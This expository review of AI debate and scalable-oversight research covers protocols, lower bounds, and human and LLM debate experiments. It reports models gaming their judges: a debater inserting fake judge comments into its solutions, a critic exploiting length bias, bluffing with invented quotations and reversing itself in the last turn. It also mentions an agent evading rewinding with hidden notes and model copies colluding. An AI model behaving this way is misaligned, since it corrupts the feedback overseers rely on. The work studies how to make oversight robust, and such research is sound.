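Guan and Hou also conclude that the failures are structural and not a result of the models' size, but the experiment can't show this. They list small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts among the likely causes. They describe two comparison systems, a model that answers directly and an ordinary recursive debate, but report no results for either. If the same models had learned to answer directly in the same number of updates, that would have suggested the debate game was the problem.

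The setup also differed from the theory in important ways. Bob learned from the correct answer to every subclaim, whereas in the protocol the judge decides only the last one. He was rewarded for accuracy instead of for reducing Alice's payoff, so the game wasn't zero-sum. Repeating the final check can reduce noise in the verdict, but it doesn't make an argument stable, because stability depends on how the subclaims support the conclusion.

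This failure is evidence about how to train the debaters, a step that the theory leaves out. It is not a counterexample to the theorems, which don't cover a prover who can't break a claim down coherently, and Guan and Hou say that it doesn't refute the framework. Good probabilities for free-form claims seem hard to learn, and with poor ones, Alice's rewards are mostly noise. Her average payoff stayed low, as the theory predicts when training fails.

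The experiment did not test obfuscated arguments because it included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. Guan and Hou propose building up to such a test in stages. Researchers would first train Bob on subclaims that a program can check, such as whether a quotation appears in the passage, until his probabilities are reliable. Alice would start learning only after that, and arguments with hidden flaws would come last.

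## Debate that penalises fragile arguments, and a proof of its limits

Prover-estimator debate needs Bob to give good probabilities for claims he may be unable to check, and the small models that Guan and Hou trained did not learn to do this. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that covers the same class of arguments but doesn't require Bob to give probabilities. Alice states an answer to each of her subclaims, and Bob either shows that her argument is too fragile or picks a subclaim to pursue.

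### Bob's two options

In their example, an AI agent has carried out a research project in social science, and Alice defends the result. One of her claims is that a statistical assumption is justified. Everyone agrees to accept this claim if most published papers in the field are correct and support it.

Before the debate, the participants fix the rule for combining subclaims (here a majority vote), the number of levels d, and a limit ρ on how fragile a step may be. The debate then goes as follows:

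1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits the current claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. She loses if the agreed rule, applied to these answers, doesn't give the answer she is defending.
3. Bob calculates how fragile this step is. If it exceeds the limit, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob draws one subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the rule and Alice's answers. This becomes the current claim, and the debaters return to step 2.
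5. After d levels, the judge answers the claim that is left. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's, and Bob wins if it doesn't.

Suppose there are 99 papers, so that 50 make a majority. Alice says that 66 support her, but she is lying and at most 49 do. At least 17 of her 66 papers therefore don't support her. Even if Bob doesn't know which ones they are, he can pick one of the 66 at random and catch her with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%.

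If Alice says that exactly 50 papers support her, one wrong paper is enough to make her conclusion false, and Bob's chance of picking it can be as low as 1 in 50. He would have to check all 50 to be sure she is right.

| Papers that Alice says support her | Fewest that must be wrong if she is lying | ρ | Bob's chance per check, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
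| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |

With a limit of 4, Alice needs at least 66 papers, or two thirds of the literature.

### Fractional block sensitivity

The number ρ in the table is the fractional block sensitivity of Alice's step. Li and colleagues took this measure from query complexity, the study of how much of its input an algorithm has to read.

Write z for the list of Alice's answers and f for the rule that turns them into a conclusion. A block B is a set of subclaims, and z^B is the same list with the answers in B reversed. The block is sensitive if f(z^B) differs from f(z), which means that errors in exactly these places would overturn the conclusion. Now give each sensitive block a weight w_B of zero or more, and make the total as large as possible:

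maximise Σ w_B, where, for every subclaim i, the weights of the blocks that contain i add up to at most 1.

The largest possible total, ρ, measures how well a liar can hide. If Alice chooses a block at random, in proportion to the weights, and gives wrong answers exactly there, her conclusion is always wrong, but each single answer is wrong with probability at most 1/ρ. With 50 supporting papers out of 99, each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself and can have weight 1, so ρ is 50. Bob can also use these weights to prove that the step is too fragile, since anyone can add them up.

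This is a linear program, a problem of making a sum as large or as small as possible while other sums stay within limits. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimum. In the dual, Bob gives each subclaim a weight t_i of zero or more and makes the total as small as possible:

minimise Σ t_i, where, for every sensitive block B, the weights of the subclaims in B add up to at least 1.

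Bob then picks subclaim i with probability t_i divided by the total. With 66 supporting papers, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of them, so giving each paper a weight of 1/17 is enough. The weights total 66/17, or about 3.9.

Bob's weights can be unequal. Suppose a claim counts as true if a drug trial was properly run and at least one of two replications confirmed it, and Alice says that the trial was properly run and both replications confirmed it. Her conclusion is false only if the trial was faulty or both replications failed. Bob gives the trial a weight of 1 and each replication a weight of 1/2, so ρ is 2. He checks the trial half of the time and each replication a quarter of the time. If her conclusion is false, he catches a lie at least half of the time. If he picked all three equally often, he would catch a faulty trial only a third of the time.

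The calculation is a single division for a majority vote but could be very slow for a complicated rule, because the dual has one condition for each sensitive block and 99 subclaims can form up to 2^99 blocks. The theorems give Alice's running time but not the time Bob needs to solve his linear program.

### A million claims and 190 checks

The guarantee carries over to deeper debates. Suppose Alice's conclusion is false. Her answers imply that conclusion, so some must be wrong, and correcting all the wrong ones would overturn it. The wrong answers therefore form a sensitive block. Bob's weights on this block add up to at least 1, out of a total of at most ρ, so he picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend a false subclaim, and the same reasoning applies to it. After d levels, Bob wins with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

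With 99 subclaims per step and three levels, the tree has 99 × 99 × 99, or 970,299, basic claims at the bottom. If ρ is at most 4, each run of the debate catches a lying Alice with probability at least 1/64. An honest Alice who answers everything correctly never loses, so a single loss shows that she lied. About 190 runs are enough to catch a liar with 95% probability, and the judge answers one basic claim in each.

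Alice also does little work in each run. She states 99 answers at each of three levels, 297 in all, and never writes out the tree. Doubly-efficient debate could settle the same question with one query to the judge, but the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 basic claims. Alice's advantage disappears when the argument is fragile. If she could rely on 50 papers out of 99 at every step, Bob's chance per run could fall to 1 in 125,000, and 95% confidence would take about 375,000 runs.

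### A guarantee for each question

In prover-estimator debate, Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, and the guarantee holds only on average over many questions. In this protocol, Bob's procedure depends only on the rule and the answers Alice has just given. It works against any strategy Alice uses and on each question separately, so she can't get away with misleading answers on a rare type of question. This is an improvement for someone who wants to know whether one particular bridge is safe.

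The new protocol also requires less of an honest Alice. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists as an open problem that, in prover-estimator debate, Alice has to estimate probabilities accurately to know which subclaim to pursue. In the new protocol, Bob chooses the subclaim, so Alice needs only the answers, though she must still be able to answer every subclaim. AISI also asks for a protocol that brings back counterarguments. Li and colleagues do not provide one, since Bob can object to an argument's structure but can't reply to its content.

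They describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters, but for Bob this is only approximately true, and only over many runs. In a single run, a Bob who happened to know which paper was wrong would pick it and win every time, while the prescribed procedure might win only one time in four. Over enough runs the procedure almost always wins, so a cleverer Bob could gain hardly anything more.

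### When an honest Alice loses

The protocol rejects fragile arguments even when they are right. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support Alice and she truthfully says so, she loses at once. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, prover-estimator debate gives no answer to questions that lack a stable argument.

The new protocol has no such outcome, which could give Alice a bad incentive. If she exaggerates by citing 66 papers in her support, 16 of them falsely, a single check exposes her only 24% of the time, so she does better by exaggerating than by telling the truth. With 20 checks she would lose more than 99% of the time, so repetition removes most of the incentive. Developers could remove the rest by letting Alice withdraw without a penalty.

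Small mistakes are a harder problem. The conclusion "most papers support this" can still hold with 16 errors among 66 papers, but the rule that one loss exposes a lie fails if even one error makes an honest debater lose. Suppose one basic claim in a hundred is decided against an honest Alice because she or the judge makes a mistake. Over 190 runs, she then has about an 85% chance of losing at least once.

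One could compare how often Alice loses instead of reacting to a single loss, but this would take many more runs. In this example, an honest Alice would lose 1% of her runs and a liar might lose as few as 2.5%. Wei Dai had raised a similar objection in 2018, pointing out that Bob could attack the one point an honest Alice had overrated. The theorems assume that she answers every subclaim correctly and that the judge is always right, so the issue doesn't arise in them.

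### Why better rules cannot help much

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better with the same arguments. To make the result as strong as possible, they merge an honest Bob and the judge into a single checker that sees the whole tree of subclaims, talks with Alice as much as it likes, and chooses each question in light of earlier answers. The checker can learn what people would say about the basic claims only by asking, and each basic claim requires a separate question.

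If every step in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that gives the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions. For ρ = 4, three levels and 95% reliability, the minimum is 58 questions. The protocol uses about 190, so a better checker could reduce the number by at most a factor of about three.

The proof uses an adversary who knows how the checker behaves but not its random choices. In a single step with ρ = 4, the adversary draws a sensitive block at random, using the weights w_B. Each subclaim is in the block with probability at most 1/4, so on average at most a quarter of the checker's questions fall inside it. There must therefore be some specific block that receives, on average, at most a quarter of the questions. The adversary reverses the true answers in that block, which overturns the conclusion. Unless the checker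 asks about something in the block, it gets the same answers as before, and Alice can behave the same way too.

With more levels, the adversary chooses a block of subclaims at the top, then a block inside each of those subclaims, and so on. The share of questions that fall in the chosen blocks shrinks by a factor of ρ at each level. After three levels with ρ = 4, a checker with six questions has at most a 6/64 chance, about 9%, of noticing any difference.

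The bound counts Bob's questions together with the judge's, so it does not contradict doubly-efficient debate, where only the judge's share is small.

The bound also quantifies the obfuscated arguments problem. In Barnes and Christiano's construction, each claim depends on two others both being true, so ρ is 2. After ten levels, ρ^d is 1,024, which is also the number of leaves. If the leaves are unrelated questions, no protocol can find the false one with far fewer questions than it would take to check them all. A limit of ρ = 4 would not reject this argument, because a step with two subclaims cannot have a ρ above 2. Debate saves work only when ρ is well below the number of subclaims per step.

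There are still ways around the bound. It applies to a given tree, so Alice may find a sturdier argument for the same conclusion, for example by replacing claims about the factors of RSA-2048 with a primality test. Li and colleagues also suggest that Bob might exploit limits on Alice's computing power, since the proof lets her use any strategy. For example, he could test her claims about factoring on numbers he had made himself by multiplying two primes.

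Otherwise, progress requires knowing something about human judgement beyond the answers judges give. All debate theory so far treats the judge as a black box, and the new protocol is already close to the best possible within that model.

### Results that survive a black box

In complexity theory, a result relativises if it stays true when everyone involved can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. The theorem that debate can solve PSPACE problems relativises, because Alice and Bob can take turns as before and the judge's final check can include a question to the oracle.

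The single-prover theorem IP = PSPACE does not relativise, because its proof turns logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "A and B" becomes A × B, and "A or B" becomes 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B). The checker then puts in other numbers, such as 5 or 17, because a false formula that agrees with the true one at 0 and 1 usually differs from it at other values. Human judgment can't be extended to such numbers, since a person can say whether a study is flawed but not what would follow if "the study is flawed" had the value 17.

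According to *How to Avoid Debate*, the alignment team at AISI holds that a result about interactive proofs has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety, because the checkers are people. Li and colleagues likewise consider it implausible that anyone could adapt this kind of arithmetic to people, since that would essentially mean reading the code that implements human judgement.

### One model without an opponent

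In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob needs no special knowledge of the subject. He solves a linear program and draws a random number, and the judge's computer could do both if the rule for combining subclaims is explicit. This raises the question of when a judge could do without a second debater.

*How to Avoid Debate*, published in July 2026, pursues this possibility. It objects that debate requires two equally capable models with proper incentives to compete, one of them truthful, and that these requirements may not be realistic.

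The objection applies to some protocols more than others. Doubly-efficient debate lets the dishonest side have far more computing power than the honest side, but prover-estimator debate needs a Bob who can see what Alice sees. No protocol needs a model with an honest character, because honesty is supposed to be the best way for Bob to win. But training might not find this strategy, and two copies of the same model might learn to cooperate.

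Removing Bob leaves a single prover, and Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover method can efficiently check every computation that uses a black box. *How to Avoid Debate* explains the idea with a computation that queries the black box many times and depends on every answer. For example, to check whether an odd number of 1,000 people would say "yes", a judge without Bob's help has to check all 1,000 answers.

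A single prover can still work if the computation is robust. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. This is a natural condition for human judgement, which contains errors anyway, and developers might achieve it by asking several people and taking the majority answer. The shortest of the protocols for this case has four steps:

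1. Alice runs the whole computation and records every question to the oracle and every answer.
2. She sends the judge a short fingerprint of the record, made with a cryptographic hash function, so that she can't change the record later.
3. She proves that a record with this fingerprint leads to her conclusion. The human answers are now ordinary data in the record, so this step involves no black box, and standard proof methods work.
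4. The judge picks entries at random. Alice reveals them, and the judge puts the same questions to the oracle.

If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, 2/ε random checks have at most a 14% chance of missing them all. For ε = 5%, this takes 40 checks. If fewer answers are wrong, the conclusion is correct anyway. The hash function protects the judge only if Alice lacks the computing power to break it. *How to Avoid Debate* also gives versions without this assumption, but in those the judge's work grows with the size of the computation.

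Robustness is a stricter condition than low fractional block sensitivity because it treats all answers alike. The three-level tree of papers can fail with 4,913 (17 × 17 × 17) wrong answers among 970,299 basic claims, or about 0.5%. Uniform random checks would need about 590 questions for 95% confidence, compared with 190 when Bob concentrates on the claims that matter. Alice would also have to work through the whole tree in advance. The judge must know from the start which computation Alice is supposed to run, whereas in a recursive debate she builds the argument as she goes. The paper leaves open how to check a task that nobody can describe as a computation.

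The other condition is that a polynomial of low degree describes the oracle. The judge then needs to ask the oracle only one question, however fragile the computation is. Alice commits to one polynomial that encodes all her questions and another that encodes all the answers. The judge picks a random number, evaluates both polynomials there and asks the oracle whether the two values match. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a false record almost certainly fails this check.

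This shows what one can gain by not treating the oracle as a black box. But the oracle must answer for numbers that correspond to no real question, and the same requirement stops IP = PSPACE from applying to people. A database can be extended to answer for such numbers, and the paper presents the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

### Rewinding the model

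In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) replace the cryptography with the ability to save a model's state and restore it later, which developers have but most customers of a computing service don't. After Alice has fixed her record, the judge asks about one entry, restores her to the saved state, and asks about another. She never knows what else the judge has asked, so she can't adjust her answers accordingly. Barnes and Christiano's cross-examination uses the same idea, but there an opponent asks the questions.

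For ε-robust computations, the judge again needs to ask the oracle on the order of 1/ε questions. The guarantee holds even if Alice has unlimited computing power, but the work required of her grows only in proportion to the size of the computation. The judge, or a computer acting for the judge, has to read the description of the computation once in advance.

Guan and colleagues tested this with the handwritten digits from the 2018 paper. Their oracle was a classifier built like that paper's judge, which guesses a digit from six visible pixels. The computation ran the classifier on many random selections of six pixels from one image and checked whether most of its guesses were a certain digit. As the number of selections grew from 256 to about 67 million, the number of questions the judge needed stayed between 74 and 80, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result.

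The number of questions was small because these computations were robust, tolerating about 30% wrong answers. Guan and colleagues had chosen 50 images for which a small version of the computation was robust. They also note that, for a simple majority, the judge could estimate the result without a prover by sampling about as many selections. Their method becomes useful when later questions depend on earlier answers or when the computation processes the answers further, but the experiment included neither case.

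The method saved the judge time only on computations with more than about seven million selections. At the largest size, the judge's side took about an eighth as long as running the computation directly. Alice took about 60 times as long as a direct run. The oracle in these tests was a table of stored answers. With human answers, which are slow and expensive, the judge would benefit at much smaller sizes.

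The guarantee from rewinding also fails if Alice can leave herself notes in any storage that the judge doesn't restore along with her. This could be hard to rule out for an AI agent that writes files or uses the internet.

### Signed answers

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, also assume more than a plain black box. Their oracle signs each answer with a digital signature that nobody else can forge. Alice can then prove that her record contains only genuine answers, and the judge can check this proof without asking the oracle again. This method works for every computation, including the fragile ones that both robustness and a limit on ρ exclude, and it needs no honest opponent.

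This is useful when the oracle is a laboratory that signs its measurements. It helps less when human judgement is scarce, because a person must give and sign every answer Alice uses, whereas in debate most of these answers are only predictions.

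## Debate experiments with people and language models

The theorems describe how debates end when the debaters play perfectly and the judge makes no mistakes. Since 2022, researchers have tested how real judges respond to debates and, more recently, whether training a model to win debates improves its answers.

Many of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single debater argues for one answer with no opponent. In most versions, the experimenters choose the answer, which is wrong half the time.

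### Can judges follow a debate?

The first experiments found no benefit from debate. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used multiple-choice questions about long passages. Writers who knew a passage wrote one convincing argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. People who had not read the whole passage then tried to pick the right answer, and the arguments did not help them. The team added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), but people still did about as well without arguments as with them.

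A different setup gave a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), for which Michael and colleagues hired human debaters from New York University's debate team. The debaters could read the passage, but the judge could not. Judges of these debates were more accurate than people who listened to a single consultant, and they reached their verdicts with less information.

These results are compatible because Parrish and colleagues compared debate with giving the judge no arguments, while the other team compared it with consultancy. A consultant who lies half of the time may leave a judge worse off than no arguments would, so debate can do better than consultancy and still do no better than no arguments. The debates also differed in length and in the debaters' skill, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most.

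Michael and colleagues also compared their human debaters with AI ones. Judges did better in debates and worse in consultancy with the humans, who were more skilled than the AI debaters. Supporters of debate would hope for the same pattern as AI systems improve, but this evidence comes from comparing people with 2023 models.

Khan and colleagues then used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They assigned each model an answer to defend and again hid the passage from the judge. To make the debaters more persuasive, they generated several arguments for a turn and kept the one the judge found most convincing. Judges answered more accurately when the debaters were more persuasive.

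Debaters can help the judge just by quoting a hidden passage, much as they could by revealing hidden pixels in the 2018 experiment. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Part of the earlier gain may therefore have come from finding evidence for the judge rather than exposing lies. They also cite *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), which tested debate on mathematics, programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. On these problems, the gains over consultancy were smaller, and debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question alone.

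### Judges who start out wrong

In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried about judges who already believe the lie. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues tested this with 507 people across several experiments. They chose subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants started with a false belief about their subject, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. In the main experiment, each person chose between two statements on a narrower point, read one debate about it and chose again.

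Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. One had to defend the true statement and the other the false one, in three turns of at most 100 words each. The judge was allowed to see all the evidence the debaters had, so their only advantage over the judge was greater knowledge.

Judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. In the consultancy group, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement after debate is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also happened to start about ten points lower than the consultancy group. People who guess twice tend to end up near 50% the second time, so part of the improvement may have nothing to do with the debate.

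Combining several judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped individual answers and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Confidence also predicted accuracy by itself. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, though they were only 28% of the sample.

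AI judges gave mixed results with the same debates:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 (four billion parameters) | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, which left little room for a debate to improve their answers.

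The team tried to correct for this by instructing models to hold a false belief about the subject. After a debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy under this instruction rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. However, a model instructed to hold a belief is role-playing, and it may refuse to change its mind only because it follows instructions well. Its refusal is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a debate about its own mistakes.

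The experiments with panels of AI judges are relevant to another idea from 2018, using several judges. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up right answers 16.5% of the time during discussion and wrong ones 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, they gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8%. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% but did not improve the accuracy of the panels of copies. This fits Irving and Askell's warning that extra judges add little when they share the same bias.

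### A critic for an answer the judge can see

Elasky and colleagues studied a simpler game in which one model writes a solution and a second model, the critic, says whether it is correct and why. A weaker model from the same family then judges the solution. The game is not zero-sum, because the critic may agree with the solution and both models can win.

*When does debate help a weak judge* (2026) added more than 700 mathematics problems to an earlier set of 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from a test called ARC-AGI-2. Most of the solutions were correct, so a judge could look accurate by approving everything. The experiments therefore used macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to how well the judge recognises correct solutions and wrong ones. If 60% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves all of them has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of 0.375.

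The table shows the judge's macro-F1 for each set of material it could read. The "With a defence" column gives the results for consultancy, where the model that wrote the solution also argues for it. In the last column, both models also give rebuttals.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | With a defence | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
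| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
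| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight rows as successes for debate over consultancy. In one of the five, mathematics with the gpt-oss judge, the judge did as well with the solution alone (the "Solution only" column) as with the full debate. Consultancy scored worse there only because the defence misled the judge. In the other four, a single critique improved on the solution alone by between 0.07 and 0.19.

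Debate helped on the programs and puzzles when two conditions held. The critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. On the programming problems, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16–31% once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues treat the two conditions as a hypothesis because this comparison included only five pairs of models.

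Even the more successful judges may have relied heavily on the critic's opinion. For the larger Qwen models on programming problems, the judge's recall (roughly, how often it reached the right verdict) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Problems the critic gets wrong are probably also harder for the judge, which explains some of this gap. But Elasky and colleagues think much of debate's success in these experiments came from the judge "rubber stamping" a more capable critic.

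That is a problem for a theory in which the judge protects the debate against liars. The critic in these experiments had little reason to lie, so trusting it usually helped the judge. A commenter on the post said the setup sounded like "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. The team agreed and said it wants to test both adversarial and non-adversarial versions under training.

### Does training to win produce better answers?

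Better verdicts are useful only if training on them leads to better answers. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates about long passages. Each debater defended an assigned answer, which was wrong half of the time. AI judges answered more accurately when the debaters had been trained, but training consultants to persuade the judge didn't improve accuracy. However, the experiment measured the judge's answers, and debaters that are assigned an answer can't learn to choose better ones.

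In August 2026, Google DeepMind published a more direct test, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, works like RLHF but uses a model in place of the human raters. The team trained a model on competition mathematics problems, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge stayed the same throughout and never saw the correct answers.

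In the debate version, Alice writes a solution, and Bob then writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the experiment. The judge decides eight times whether Alice's final answer is right. If six of the eight verdicts favor her, Alice gets 0.75 points and Bob gets 0.25. The same model plays both roles and learns from both. In the comparison version there is no Bob, and the judge reads only Alice's solution.

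Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. This is judge hacking, which means getting higher scores by exploiting the judge's errors without giving better answers. Alice learned to insert fake remarks from the judge or Bob into her solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's explanations also shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

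With Bob, Alice's accuracy rose and then stayed near its peak. The peak itself was only slightly higher:

| What Alice was trained on | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdicts, without Bob | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdicts, with Bob | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. The team puts the probability that debate really had the higher peak at 99.9%, but says this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The team also did only three runs without Bob, four with him and one with the correct answers.

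The team considers the lack of a decline in accuracy more important than the height of the peak. On a task where nobody knows the right answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop training then.

The DeepMind team also looked for the cycle of forgetting that Irving and colleagues had worried about in 2018. It let Alice play against earlier and later versions of Bob and saw no clear cycles. Both players improved in the first part of training and then levelled off.

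In another test, the team instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Alice did so at first, sometimes revealing the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then overrode the instruction, and Alice's accuracy peaked at about the same level as before. The team calls this a mild test because a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one following an instruction.

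### When the critic hacks the judge

Bob's word limit was necessary. In early experiments without one, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques, won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The judge was biased toward long texts, and Bob exploited this. The team now thinks debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players in some way.

Even with the limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters and complained about ambiguities in the wording of the problem, though he also pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning. In one version of his instructions, he was supposed to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, and in another he was supposed to make the strongest case against Alice. After training, he behaved the same way under both, because he earned points only when the judge rejected her solution.

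Bob has to attack every solution, including the correct ones. The DeepMind team accepts this to some extent. They explain that after training they would keep only Alice's first answer, so it matters little if Bob lies, provided that his attacks force her to write solutions that are correct and easy to check. This is a weaker goal than that of Irving and colleagues, who hoped in 2018 that both debaters would try to tell the truth.

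A word limit stops Bob from flooding the judge with text, but it may also stop him from explaining a subtle mistake.

In a separate experiment, the DeepMind team tested whether Bob could learn to be a better critic. They kept Alice fixed and trained Bob with the correct answers, rewarding him for leading the judge to the right verdict. He improved only slowly, even though he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones well enough when the team rewarded him just for classifying them. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues had found a similar gap between recognising a flawed summary and saying what is wrong with it. The DeepMind team suspects that the judge's verdicts were too noisy, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely. Either way, the result counts against the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

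In a concurrent experiment, which the DeepMind team discusses, the solutions improved while the judging got worse. It used the same kind of game with easier mathematics problems and a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a version with more turns, the critic first agreed with the solution, then denounced it in the final turn, when nobody could reply.

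The solutions nevertheless became more accurate. This is possible because training compares several attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, correct solutions still receive more reward on average. The training signal weakens as the judge gets worse, and it would disappear if the critic were equally convincing against every solution.

The DeepMind team suggests this experiment had a different result partly because the model could already solve most of the problems. The other researchers had limited its hidden reasoning to 768 tokens (pieces of words), which the DeepMind team thinks they did to make it weaker. Their main results also came from a single training run per version, so the two experiments don't show which setup reduces judge hacking in general.

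### Do more rounds help?

Most of the theory relies on long debates, but the experiments give them less support. Elasky and colleagues found that nearly all of debate's benefit came from the critic's first speech. For the model pairs where debate helped with programs and puzzles, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94–99% of the time.

The DeepMind team likewise found no advantage in letting Alice reply to Bob when it used its normal judge. It then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its explanations to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, Bob often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply now helped a great deal, bringing her accuracy close to its level with the normal judge and a single critique.

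Rebuttals seem to be useful when the critic has an incentive to make false accusations. The critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiments had little incentive to do so, which left little to rebut. Training gives Bob that incentive, and a weak judge can't spot false accusations without Alice's help.

Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, an alignment research group, studied the same question in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). They used best-of-N, which generates many attempts and keeps the one that scores best, to approximate training without training any models.

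For each question, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each question took more than 50,000 calls to the debater model and cost about $500, so they used only 28 questions in their main experiments. A weaker judge then scored the results.

Suppose the judge gives solution A a 90% chance of being right and solution B 70%. After the strongest critique of each, the judge lowers A to 20% and B to 60%. A proposer who only has to please the judge picks A, but one who expects a good critic picks B. The researchers then checked how often the chosen solution was correct.

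On programming problems, picking the solution the judge liked best led the judge to approve more solutions, but fewer of them were correct. Adding a critic reversed this, and adding rebuttals improved accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on visual puzzles. On proofs written in Lean, a critic helped but rebuttals reduced accuracy. Giving the proposer more time to think worked better than any debate on these proofs, but worse than debate on the other tasks.

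In one of their examples, a program was supposed to calculate how many steps a random walk needs on average to visit every point of a star-shaped network, but it used a wrong formula. A weak critique checked the formula on a network with a centre and two outer points and accepted its answer of 6, which left the judge 59% confident in the program. A stronger critique claimed that the right answer was 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

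The right answer is 5. The first step always reaches one outer point. From there, each attempt to reach the other takes two steps and succeeds half of the time, so it takes four more steps on average. The stronger critique contained a real case where the program fails but gave the wrong answer for it, and the judge did not notice the error. The verdict was right, but an equally confident miscalculation could have led the judge to reject a correct program.

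### Does the opponent have to improve too?

Debate is supposed to work because both sides try to win. Gould and colleagues tested this by comparing a critic that gives an ordinary critique with one that picks the most damaging of ten critiques. Neither the stronger critic nor stronger rebuttals measurably changed the proposer's accuracy. In most cases, instructing a model to attack the solution was enough.

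They call this result inconclusive because their method was too noisy to detect small improvements and the questions may have been so easy that an ordinary critic was enough. In a follow-up, they found that extra critiques did help when they averaged the judge's scores over all of them. So much of the benefit of more critiques may come from reducing noise in the judge's scores rather than from finding a better argument.

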